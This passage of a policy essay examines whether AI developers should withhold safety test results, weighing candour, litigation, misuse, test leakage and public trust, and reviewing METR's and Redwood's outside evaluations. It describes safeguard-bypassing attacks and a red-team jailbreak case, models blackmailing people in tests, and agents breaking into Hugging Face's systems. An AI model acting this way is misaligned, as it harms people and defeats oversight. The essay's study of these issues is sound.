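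Members of these industries also suffer from one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a nuclear accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all other American reactors can owe more than $150 million per reactor. Most utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies, so they did not lose customers by helping one another. Airlines do compete, but a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them.

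| Condition | Nuclear plants | Airlines | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator with its own powers | The NRC inspects every plant and can shut it | The FAA inspects airlines and can ground aircraft | The European Commission can demand documents and test models; officials in California, New York and Illinois have no express right to unredacted findings |
| Peers exposed to one another's accidents | Strong, through shared liability and public opinion | Moderate | Moderate, through public opinion and new rules, but with intense competition |
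| Pooled lessons | INPO circulates reports and enforces the most serious recommendations | NASA publishes anonymised reports | Limited sharing through an industry body |

The main industry body for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through it to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in dangerous capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on an online forum, welcomes the agreement but notes that its full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how binding it is. The public description also doesn't mention sharing fixes. A commenter on the essay asked how many staff the body has and whom they answer to. INPO, by contrast, can tell a member to make a repair and later send a team to check.

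AI evaluations also differ from the mistakes that pilots report. A pilot may be the only person who knows about an error, so the FAA depends on the pilot to volunteer it. A developer runs a safety test on purpose, and the law can require it to run the test and keep the results. The law can less easily make a developer put effort into the test, so a promise not to publish every failure might lead developers to search for failures more honestly.

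In the invented case, the candour argument supports withholding the red team's names, interviews and working notes from the public. Both industries let the public see serious events and mostly protect what people say about errors and weaknesses, so neither is a precedent for withholding the 3-in-10 figure from everyone. The argument for withholding it from a regulator is even weaker if the regulator excuses faults that a developer reports and fixes.

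### Documents that end up in court

Sharing a finding can also help people who later sue the developer. Suppose someone gets past the classifier and releases a pathogen, and the victims' lawyers obtain the red team's report. They could argue that the company knew its safeguard failed in 30% of trials and released the model anyway, which might persuade a jury to award punitive damages.

Lawyers could demand the report from the developer even without an outside reviewer. But a reviewer creates more documents, such as emails and draft criticisms, that the developer doesn't control and usually can't keep from a court, even with a confidentiality agreement. INPO had the same problem. GAO noted that a party to a licensing dispute might obtain INPO's evaluations by subpoena.

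American courts have disagreed about whether to protect such material. A federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for an airline's safety reports in 1997, after a crash near Cali, Colombia. A federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise one in 2008, after a crash at Lexington. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected a privilege for routine safety reviews a company held before an accident. The court doubted that companies would stop reviewing their safety just because a litigant might read the results, since companies also want to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

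Withholding findings can create greater legal risks than sharing them. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites General Motors, which knew about a faulty ignition switch that could turn off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, but didn't recall the cars until about ten years later. The company paid $625 million on 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government. A developer's lawyers might still advise against sharing a document, because the risks of sharing it are easier to see than the losses from a disaster that may never happen.

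Legislators can reduce this risk without hiding the result. Congress did this for medicine in 2005, when it protected the analyses that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations but not the patients' original records. A similar law for AI could protect the red team's discussion of what went wrong while still letting courts obtain the ten transcripts and the failure rate. The legal-exposure argument supports withholding some candid analysis from litigants, but not keeping everything from a regulator.

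### Dangerous details and leaked tests

The misuse argument is strongest for the wording of a working attack, because an attacker could copy it without any of the red team's skill. Attacks can also work on models other than the one they were designed for. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used small, freely available models to find strings of text that defeated safeguards, and many also worked on commercial chatbots. Publishing an attack on one developer's classifier could therefore put other developers' users at risk.

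Some of this danger fades once the flaw is fixed. Software security researchers usually report a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Google's Project Zero, for instance, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. The developer in the invented case could likewise publish its attack once it and its rivals had repaired their classifiers. But a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are available for download can't be recalled, so an attack on one may stay dangerous indefinitely. The three harmful answers in the transcripts would also stay dangerous after the classifier is fixed, because they contain instructions for growing a pathogen.

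The misuse argument justifies delaying publication of some details and permanently withholding others. It justifies at most a short delay in publishing the failure rate, until the repair is made.

Developers may also train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a safeguard fails against 30% of attacks, and the developer trains it to block 60% of the attacks on a published list. If the other 40% still succeed at the old rate, the measured failure rate falls to 12% (0.4 × 30%), but an attacker who invents a new method may still succeed 30% of the time.

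Leaked questions distort some scores more than others. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions to match a popular public mathematics test. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models showed little or no drop. The effect could be larger for a safety test with few questions, since there is less to memorise.

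*On closed-door AI safety research* raises a more speculative worry, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people may become more likely to deceive. Turner suggests filtering such text out of training data and does not think people should stop publishing their concerns.

Leakage is a good reason to keep test questions private while evaluators are still using them. Evaluators can publish the questions when they retire the test, unless the content is dangerous, and can publish scores and sample sizes immediately.

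### Trade secrets and misread results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". A rival that learned the method could copy it without paying for the research. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a study by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) in which employees of driverless-car companies said that even the way a company labels its data can reveal how it builds its models.

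In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington distinguished the harm done when competitors use a company's confidential information from the harm of embarrassing publicity. This distinction fits AI evaluations well. A developer can reasonably withhold its training recipe, and may delay results that would reveal an unreleased model's abilities. But it has no trade-secret reason to hide a poor result on a product already on sale, even if publishing that result could drive customers away.

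Officials and developers also worry that readers will misunderstand raw findings. INPO's evaluations list how a plant falls short of excellence, so a well-run plant can look bad to someone who doesn't know the standard. Preliminary AI results can mislead for simpler reasons, such as a grading mistake. If the half-answer in one of the ten trials turned out to be harmful, the 3-in-10 figure would become 4 in 10 within a week.

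A dispute in the comments below the essay shows how hard it is to prevent misreading. One commenter complained that news articles had vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that, in tests, the model had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. Another thought Anthropic had presented reporting users as a desirable feature. A third was able to correct this misunderstanding by quoting the published system card, in which Anthropic had described such behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes".

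This supports a short delay while staff check their work and a clear explanation published with the results, but not permanent secrecy, because Jin and colleagues found that people also misread silence.

### Other reasons for silence

Critics reply that developers also withhold safety work to protect their reputation or to stay ahead of competitors. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding". A company might want to be the only one with a safe product, or be waiting for stricter rules that would give it an advantage over less prepared rivals. It might also hide a safety technique that works but costs too much to use, since publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

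The evidence about AI developers comes mostly from what current and former staff have said:

- Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, reported resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that the company publishes most of its research relevant to such risks, but added that his own experience might not be typical.
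- A former OpenAI policy researcher found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution.
- Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The newspaper also reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.
- Two Anthropic researchers described weighing the value of publication against its costs. One said that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when it hurt commercially, though it did not publish everything.

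The essay calls this evidence limited and anecdotal, and suggests that ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished work. That seems right. The accounts are good evidence that reputation and competition sometimes influence publication, but not of how often. They also concern research papers more than evaluation results, which a company may handle differently.

OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users when it released the model in 2024. That reasoning can help outsiders judge whether a model is trying to deceive them, so hiding it withheld evidence relevant to safety. But OpenAI also argued that leaving the reasoning untrained and hidden from users would help the company monitor its models.

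Sandhaus and colleagues' study of driverless cars similarly found that employees regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive asset, and one interviewee called data "the new gold". This evidence also comes from interviews, but the participants were describing their own industry's reluctance to share crash data, which makes the commercial motive harder to dismiss.

The essay proposes comparing how often developers publish safety papers with how often they publish other research. A lower rate for safety papers would not show why developers withheld them, because safety papers are more likely to contain dangerous details. Someone with access to the unpublished work would have to check each stated reason for withholding it against the work itself.

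## Whether withholding results lowers public trust

Developers that withhold results to protect their reputation assume that publishing would reduce trust in them, while their critics assume that secrecy reduces it more. People often conflate three claims: that withholding information lowers trust, that disclosing it raises trust, and that disclosing it makes trust more accurate, so that people trust reliable organisations and distrust unreliable ones. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a redacted report might make readers suspicious even though the full report would alarm them more.

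Most of the evidence concerns governments and health authorities, because researchers have barely begun to study how people react when AI developers withhold something.

### Redacted documents and vague assurances

*Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) tested how redactions in a document affect readers' beliefs. The study used the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded soon after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed an explosion in the fuel tank, but a persistent theory holds that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up.

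In 2014 the researchers recruited 2,524 Americans online and gave them a short, balanced article about the crash and the theory. About a third then read three government documents that supported the official account. Another third read the same documents with added black boxes that seemed to hide passages but covered only blank space. The rest read recipes. Everyone then rated five statements about the crash on a six-point scale, where higher scores meant stronger belief in the conspiracy. In 2015 the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,515 new people. This time they told readers of the redacted version that the government had removed passages to protect aviation safety and national security.

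| What participants read | Average belief, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average belief, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

"Believers" are people whose average answer was above the midpoint of the scale. In 2014 the black boxes raised average belief by 0.2 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). This effect was small, but it cancelled most of the reassurance that the documents would otherwise have given. People already inclined towards conspiracy theories did not react more strongly than others.

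Compared with reading recipes unrelated to the investigation, reading the redacted documents made no significant difference to belief in the conspiracy in 2014 and lowered it in 2015. The experiments therefore give a developer a reason to redact less, but no reason to publish nothing instead of a redacted report.

Nyhan and colleagues measured belief in a conspiracy rather than trust. The statement closest to trust in an overseer was that the government had investigated the crash thoroughly and found its true cause. The black redaction boxes shifted answers to it by only 0.13 points in 2014 and 0.10 in 2015. Neither shift reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, though one came close. In both years the largest shift was on the statement that the government was covering something up. The participants were younger than the general population, and the documents supported the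 official account throughout. But Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions to have a larger effect because they remove real text.

Readers can see from blacked-out text that something is missing. The invented system card claims that the safeguards "performed robustly in most adversarial tests" and has no blacked-out text, so it might arouse less suspicion than a report in which the developer marks and justifies every cut. If so, a developer would lose more trust by choosing the more honest way of withholding a result.

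But vague wording can also lower trust. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages about a vaccine with open ones that described its good or bad features. The researchers registered their plans in advance and tested more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Vague reassurance lowered trust in health authorities and increased belief in conspiracy theories, and it did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine.

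Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Publishing the 3-in-10 failure rate might likewise put some customers off the model while improving their opinion of the developer. The comparison is imperfect because health authorities don't profit from vaccines the way a developer profits from its model. People may therefore trust a company's reassurances less, though they may also give it more credit for admitting a fault.

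Some people say that incomplete information put them off vaccines in general. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical, and about 61% of the 265, or roughly a fifth of the whole sample, felt that key information was missing. A survey like this is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people may find reasons for their doubts afterwards. About 91% of the 265 also blamed communication they could not understand, so a developer that publishes hundreds of pages of raw results may not reassure people like them either.

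Withheld results may also become public anyway. In a thesis at Central European University, Mackeviciute compared how people reacted when a city council shared information voluntarily and when someone else disclosed it. Volunteering it did not improve people's view of the council, but when they learned that the information had leaked, they were more likely to think the council untrustworthy and its procedure unfair. A developer deciding whether to withhold a bad result should therefore consider the chance that an employee or a court will release it.

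These studies give fairly good support to the claim that withholding results lowers trust, at least when people notice it, though the effects that researchers have measured precisely are small. Whether people notice matters a great deal for AI, because the laboratory game run by Jin and colleagues suggests that people are often not suspicious enough of silence. A developer that quietly omits a result may lose no trust until the result comes out.

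### What openness does to trust in government

If secrecy lowers trust, openness might seem bound to raise it. Experiments on government give this less support than reformers tend to expect.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2010), in *Transparency of public decision-making*, compared people who saw no minutes of a local council's meetings, restricted information about them, or the full minutes. Those who saw more were more negative about the council's competence than those who saw nothing. Those who saw only restricted information thought the council less honest. Full minutes show politicians disagreeing and changing their minds, which may look like incompetence to someone who has never sat through a meeting. A red team's report could have the same effect. Its readers might learn, for example, that staff had only two days, tested an older version of the model and disagreed with one another, all of which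 is common in real testing.

Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. They expected different results in the two countries because the cultures differ in how readily people accept unequal power and how much weight they give to the long term. Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in government in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. A result from one country may therefore be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would react to the same disclosure.

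In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin ran two experiments to test whether Americans trust federal agencies more when they are aware of their rights under the Freedom of Information Act. Awareness made no difference to trust or lowered it slightly. People may likewise not trust AI developers more merely because a disclosure law exists, although California's legislators hoped that more information about frontier AI would increase public trust.

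The thesis *Transparency and trust* concludes from three experiments that openness is a "hygiene factor". The term comes from research on job satisfaction, where it describes conditions such as a clean workplace, which workers resent losing but don't find motivating. On this view, people expect openness and give no extra trust for it, but they lose trust in an organisation that is less open than they expected. Withholding safety evaluation results could therefore lower trust if people expected them to be published.

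Reviews of many studies are somewhat more favourable. One meta-analysis of 436 estimates from 49 studies found that transparency has a positive effect on trust in government, though the average size, 0.13, is small by the usual conventions. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed 187 publications from 1990 to 2015 and found transparency better at increasing participation and reducing corruption than at building trust or legitimacy. Part of the positive average may reflect how researchers often measure transparency. If a survey asks the same people how open and how trustworthy their government is, those who like the government may rate it highly on both, whatever it discloses.

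An average also combines the effects of disclosing good news and bad news. Suppose half of all disclosures raise trust by 0.4 points and the other half lower it by 0.3. The average effect is a gain of 0.05 points, but no single disclosure has an effect near that size. A developer deciding whether to publish a 30% failure rate needs to know how people react to bad news from a company, and it can't learn that from the average.

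The general claim that disclosure raises trust therefore has only weak support. The best evidence for it is the vaccine experiment, in which the authorities volunteered unwelcome information. A developer that publishes only flattering results can't count on the same benefit.

### Explaining a decision without opening the process

An organisation may be able to gain some of the benefits of openness by explaining itself. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) studied this with vignettes, short invented stories that vary one detail at a time, about representatives who make decisions at a school. It measured legitimacy, meaning how willing people were to accept the way the decision was made.

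People accepted the procedure more readily when they had some insight into the reasons for the decision. According to the working-paper version of *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, decision-makers could improve legitimacy significantly by meeting in private and carefully explaining their decision afterwards. Opening the whole process improved legitimacy more than this only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally.

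This is encouraging for supporters of tiered disclosure, because a regulator that reads the full findings in private could gain acceptance by explaining why it allowed a model's release, without publishing the findings. The stakes in a school are much lower, though. In a separate paper, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) argues that openness is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs about human life or well-being. Many people find it offensive to weigh lives against money, and an open process shows officials doing so. According to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), full or partial transparency still did better than none. A regulator that accepts some risk of mass deaths in exchange for the benefits of a new model makes a trade-off involving human life, so its explanation may win less acceptance than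 a school's would.

Explaining a decision is also different from explaining why information is withheld. In the invented case, the developer's managers could say that they released the model because a second safeguard would stop most harmful answers, and readers could judge whether that reason was sensible. If the managers instead say that a confidentiality agreement prevents them from discussing the test, readers learn why they are silent but nothing about whether the release was wise. A purely procedural reason like this is therefore not the kind of explanation that worked in the school experiments.

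The 2015 version of the Flight 800 experiment tested a reason for secrecy based on harm. The government said that the missing passages could threaten aviation safety and national security. The redactions still raised belief in the conspiracy by 0.15 points, compared with 0.20 the year before. This difference doesn't show whether the explanation helped, because its 95% range runs from about −0.13 to 0.23 and the researchers did not assign people at random between the two years.

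A procedural reason for withholding results would probably reassure people less than a security reason, because a developer can give it without examining the material. If the reason is a contract, readers may see it as an excuse because the developer chose to sign it. A pending inquiry could be easier to accept because it should end, and the findings may be released afterward. These are predictions, since none of these experiments compared procedural reasons with others.

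An organisation that has to withhold results on procedural grounds can reduce the damage to trust by explaining as much of its decision as it is allowed to. It could name the tests it considered and say why it accepted the remaining risk. Negotiating a contract that allows this would help, and would involve little sacrifice when the contractor wants only to protect the wording of an attack.

### What people want from AI companies

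Polls show strong public demand for disclosure of AI test results. In June 2026 the survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether companies should have to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 55% strongly supported this, 34% supported it less strongly and 11% opposed it. 89% also supported independent review before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a risky system. Support for disclosure was almost the same among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%).

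The disclosure question mentioned no drawbacks. It also did not offer tiered disclosure as an option, so people who prefer that could easily have answered yes. The 89% figure is therefore strong evidence that Americans want companies to publish something about their tests, but it does not show that they want everything published.

Other polls suggest that people would rather have someone else check the companies' work:

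- Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, as Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* reports. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* puts the figure for independent experts at 43%.
- Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that majorities of Americans favour government regulation of AI and testing by independent experts.
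- In Britain, *UK Compass* asked 2,774 adults to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues, one of which was independent oversight. They chose safety on all six.

The Anthropic survey is unlikely to exaggerate distrust to please its sponsor, since the result is unflattering to the company. But its question was about making decisions, and someone might believe that a company reports its test results honestly and still object to its deciding how society uses AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) uses an even broader question, about whether people trust each AI brand to "do the right thing". Answers could reflect views about privacy or jobs as easily as views about safety tests. O'Neill's advice to judge trust matter by matter applies to these survey questions too, and few of them concern the disclosure of safety test results.

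Verasight asked about a disagreement between Anthropic and the US government. When asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Most respondents (56%) said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, which may partly reflect which party held the White House.

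People's opinion of AI products can improve while they remain wary of the companies that make them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Growing use of a developer's models therefore doesn't show that the public believes its safety reports.

None of these polls can show how disclosure would affect trust. People may want to see test results and still trust the companies less after reading them.

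### Experiments on AI companies

No published experiment appears to have shown an AI evaluation result to some people, withheld it from others and compared how much the two groups trusted the developer or its overseer. The closest study is *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025).

In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore rated descriptions of imaginary AI companies. Each participant read 40 descriptions, the first 13 for practice. The descriptions varied in five ways, including whether the company listened to customers, whether it followed international standards, and whether it gave full, selective or no explanations of how its technology worked. Compared with no explanation, a selective one raised a company's rating by 0.87 points and a full one raised it by 1.82 points. No other feature had a larger effect.

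Selective disclosure thus raised trust about half as much as full disclosure did. This fits the Flight 800 results, in which redacted documents did no worse than no documents but reassured people less than complete ones. It also suggests that developers could gain trust by publishing more.

The experiment differs from real disclosure of test results in three important ways. Participants read that a company gave explanations but never saw one, so they could not learn anything bad about the company from it. An account of how a model works is also less likely to embarrass a company than a failure rate. Finally, the description stated plainly that some explanations were selective, which few companies would say about their own system cards.

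Researchers have done more work on how people react when someone admits to using AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which such admissions consistently reduced trust. The amount of detail can also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested notices about the use of AI in news articles. For lifestyle articles, average trust scores were 9.94 with no notice, 10.16 with a one-line notice and 9.18 with a detailed one. For political articles, the scores stayed between 10.57 and 10.70. Readers who dislike AI-written text are reacting to the admission itself, so these results are weak evidence about safety tests. They do suggest that a developer can't assume more detail will always reassure people or have the same effect on every subject.

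### Whether disclosure makes trust more accurate

To test whether disclosure makes trust more accurate, researchers need to know how reliable something is and check whether disclosure moves people's trust towards that level. Few of the experiments on government do this. When people thought less of a council after reading its minutes, they may have learned the truth about it or misunderstood ordinary politics, and the experiment can't show which.

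*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers some direct evidence from an experiment in which people took advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive to manipulate them. Participants whose interface exposed the agent's tactics rated its advice as more biased than other participants did, with an average rating of 5.55 versus 4.30, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. Since the agent was manipulative, disclosure moved their trust in the right direction.

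Even after the researchers told everyone about the agent's incentive at the end, people who had used the interface rated the advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than people who had not. Early disclosure may work better than late disclosure because people who have already accepted advice are slow to revise their opinion of it. Alternatively, the interface users may have responded more strongly because they heard the bad news twice. If the first explanation is right, a developer that publishes a failure rate six months after a model's release will not fully correct the trust that customers have built up in the meantime.

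Trust in AI in general also fell during the experiment, whether or not people had used the interface. People applied what they had learned about one agent to others. One AI developer's frank report could therefore reduce trust in its rivals too. Some of that loss would be reasonable, because models built in similar ways often share faults, but a rival with a much better safeguard would not deserve it.

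Disclosure can also lead people to trust too much. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers about AI can create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions. In the Singapore study, a company earned 1.82 points for offering full explanations, about 13 times the 0.14 points it earned for technology that could handle a wide variety of complex situations. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the technology would work well enough for their needs. They also note that nothing in the descriptions indicated that people could understand the explanations, so explaining alone seems to have inspired confidence.

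A developer could publish documents that look open but contain little information, such as a statement that outside experts reviewed a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the public cannot learn from such a statement on its own what the reviewers found or whether the developer fixed it. They suggest that even a summary should disclose what access the reviewers had and what limitations they met, so that readers can judge how much to trust the findings.

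*Transparency and Trust in Government* sets out the theory that people who already know about a subject rely more on that knowledge, so new information should change their trust less. Most people know little about AI evaluations, which suggests that disclosures could strongly affect their trust, whether they are informative or misleading.

Even so, part of the claim about accuracy does not depend on experiments. People who have only the vague sentence in the invented system card can't trust a good safeguard more than a poor one, except by luck or by relying on someone who has seen the figures. Publishing the rate and the method makes it possible for them to tell the two apart, but does not guarantee that they will.

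Researchers could test whether publishing results makes trust more accurate. They could write two system cards, one for a safeguard that fails in 3% of trials and one for a safeguard that fails in 30%, and show each with the figure published, replaced by the vague sentence, or redacted on a misuse or contractual ground. If publication makes trust more accurate, trust in the two safeguards should differ most when readers see the figures. The researchers would need about 700 people for each version they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the black boxes in 2014. Testing whether people mind a contractual ground more than a misuse ground could take about 6,300 people for each version if the two differed by only 0.05 standard deviations.

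## Whether outside evaluators can vouch for unpublished findings

An outside evaluator who has read an unpublished finding can tell the public whether the published account of it is fair. In the invented case, the evaluator could confirm that the safeguards "performed robustly in most adversarial tests", or object that one safeguard failed in 3 of 10 trials and that the red team thought it inadequate on its own. Readers can rely on the confirmation only if the evaluator saw the relevant evidence and would have been free to object.

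Except in audits required by law, such as those due to begin in Illinois in 2028, outside evaluators mostly see a developer's files on terms the developer has accepted, usually in a contract. The fullest public record of those terms comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that has tested models from several leading developers and often describes the conditions of its work.

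### Reviews in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. One excerpt required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything based on their work. It also treated the outputs of any unreleased model, and anything the assessor created with that model, as confidential. Each version of a model counted separately.

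This last detail would matter in the invented case because the red team tested a slightly older version than the one due for release. If an outside assessor had obtained the 3-in-10 figure from that version under OpenAI's terms, it would have needed the developer's consent to publish the figure, even after the finished model went on sale. Under a second excerpt, the agreement's terms were confidential too, so an assessor might not have been able to tell readers what it had agreed to.

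OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the result. Some of its terms were looser. Under one excerpt, researchers could publish non-commercial work on publicly available versions without approval, and most confidentiality duties ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025 after a review by the company. METR's Lucas Sato, answering a question online, listed what the published version left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that none of it affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a company to review a publication that nobody intended as formal oversight. A list like this is more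 useful than an assurance alone, because readers can judge for themselves whether such material is likely to matter.

In October 2025 METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the work people gave them. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, and METR agreed after reading the unredacted report. METR also sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed employees, and said it had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. It could comment publicly on what Anthropic had redacted and whether the redactions were appropriate.

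Anthropic told METR, among other things, how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) it had used for each new model. The argument for safety rested partly on the new models being a modest step from older ones. Vouching is most useful in cases like this, where the outside evaluator has the figures needed to test a claim and the public doesn't.

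Anthropic chose the evidence and built the argument, and METR criticised what it was given. A reviewer in that position can spot a weak inference fairly easily but will often not notice that a document is missing. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that an evaluator may need assurance that the developer's information is accurate and reliable. METR asked Anthropic for formal assurances about the models. Such assurances at least make someone responsible for a false answer, but METR had few ways to check them.

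### Reviews in 2026

METR's next large review covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote a public report and published it in May.

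The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR described this arrangement as a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. A company could also leave the review without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved any of its information for release.

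The report also drew on a separate exercise in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR's published account describes no formal procedure for escalating a serious concern if Anthropic declined to act on it.

The third review began after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate what the agents had done. Reuters reports that the investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They also couldn't query the main model involved.

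OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report except an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR and Redwood nevertheless described their methods and the limits on their access, and explained how much the redactions mattered. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

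Some readers complained online that the agreement restricted the investigators to one week of the agents' activity and a fixed list of questions. Others noted in reply that OpenAI had twice given them access again when the data proved insufficient. The late transcripts show what a reviewer can miss. If METR and Redwood had not noticed the gaps, they could have written an honest report in August based on incomplete evidence, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known.

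During that investigation, the same two organisations were also running a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, says they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

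METR and Redwood stated the limits of their summary. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, they explained that the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system, and they expected later reviews to be more open. They also said that OpenAI had told them it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. This is careful vouching because readers can tell which statements rest on the evaluators' own work and which rest on the company's word.

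| Review | What the evaluators could see | Who could redact | Could the evaluators announce redactions? | Who controlled the public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation (2025) | An unreleased model and some assurances from OpenAI | OpenAI, through its right to approve publications | Yes; METR listed them | METR wrote it, and OpenAI reviewed it |
| Anthropic's sabotage report (October 2025) | The unredacted report, written answers and interviews | Anthropic, in its own report | Yes; METR commented on them | Anthropic for its report; METR wrote a separate review |
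| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Each company, for its own information | Yes, though METR noted only those it thought highly relevant | METR, with no company veto |
| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | Transcripts and other data during six days on site | OpenAI, for almost any non-public information | Yes; the report explains how much they mattered | METR and Redwood, after comments from OpenAI |
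| Monitoring pilot (October 2026) | Internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI, for sensitive information | Not independently | METR and Redwood, but they had agreed to publish only a summary |

Evaluators' access deepened over the year, but their freedom to tell the public about it did not grow to match. The monitoring pilot probably gave evaluators the closest look at a company's working systems and gave the public the least information. Both sides may have understood this as a trade, since a developer risks less by opening its code to people who will publish only a summary. There are too few reviews to establish a trend, and most of them involve METR.

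### What a redaction statement establishes

The May report opens with a redaction statement in which METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had removed further information important to METR's conclusions.

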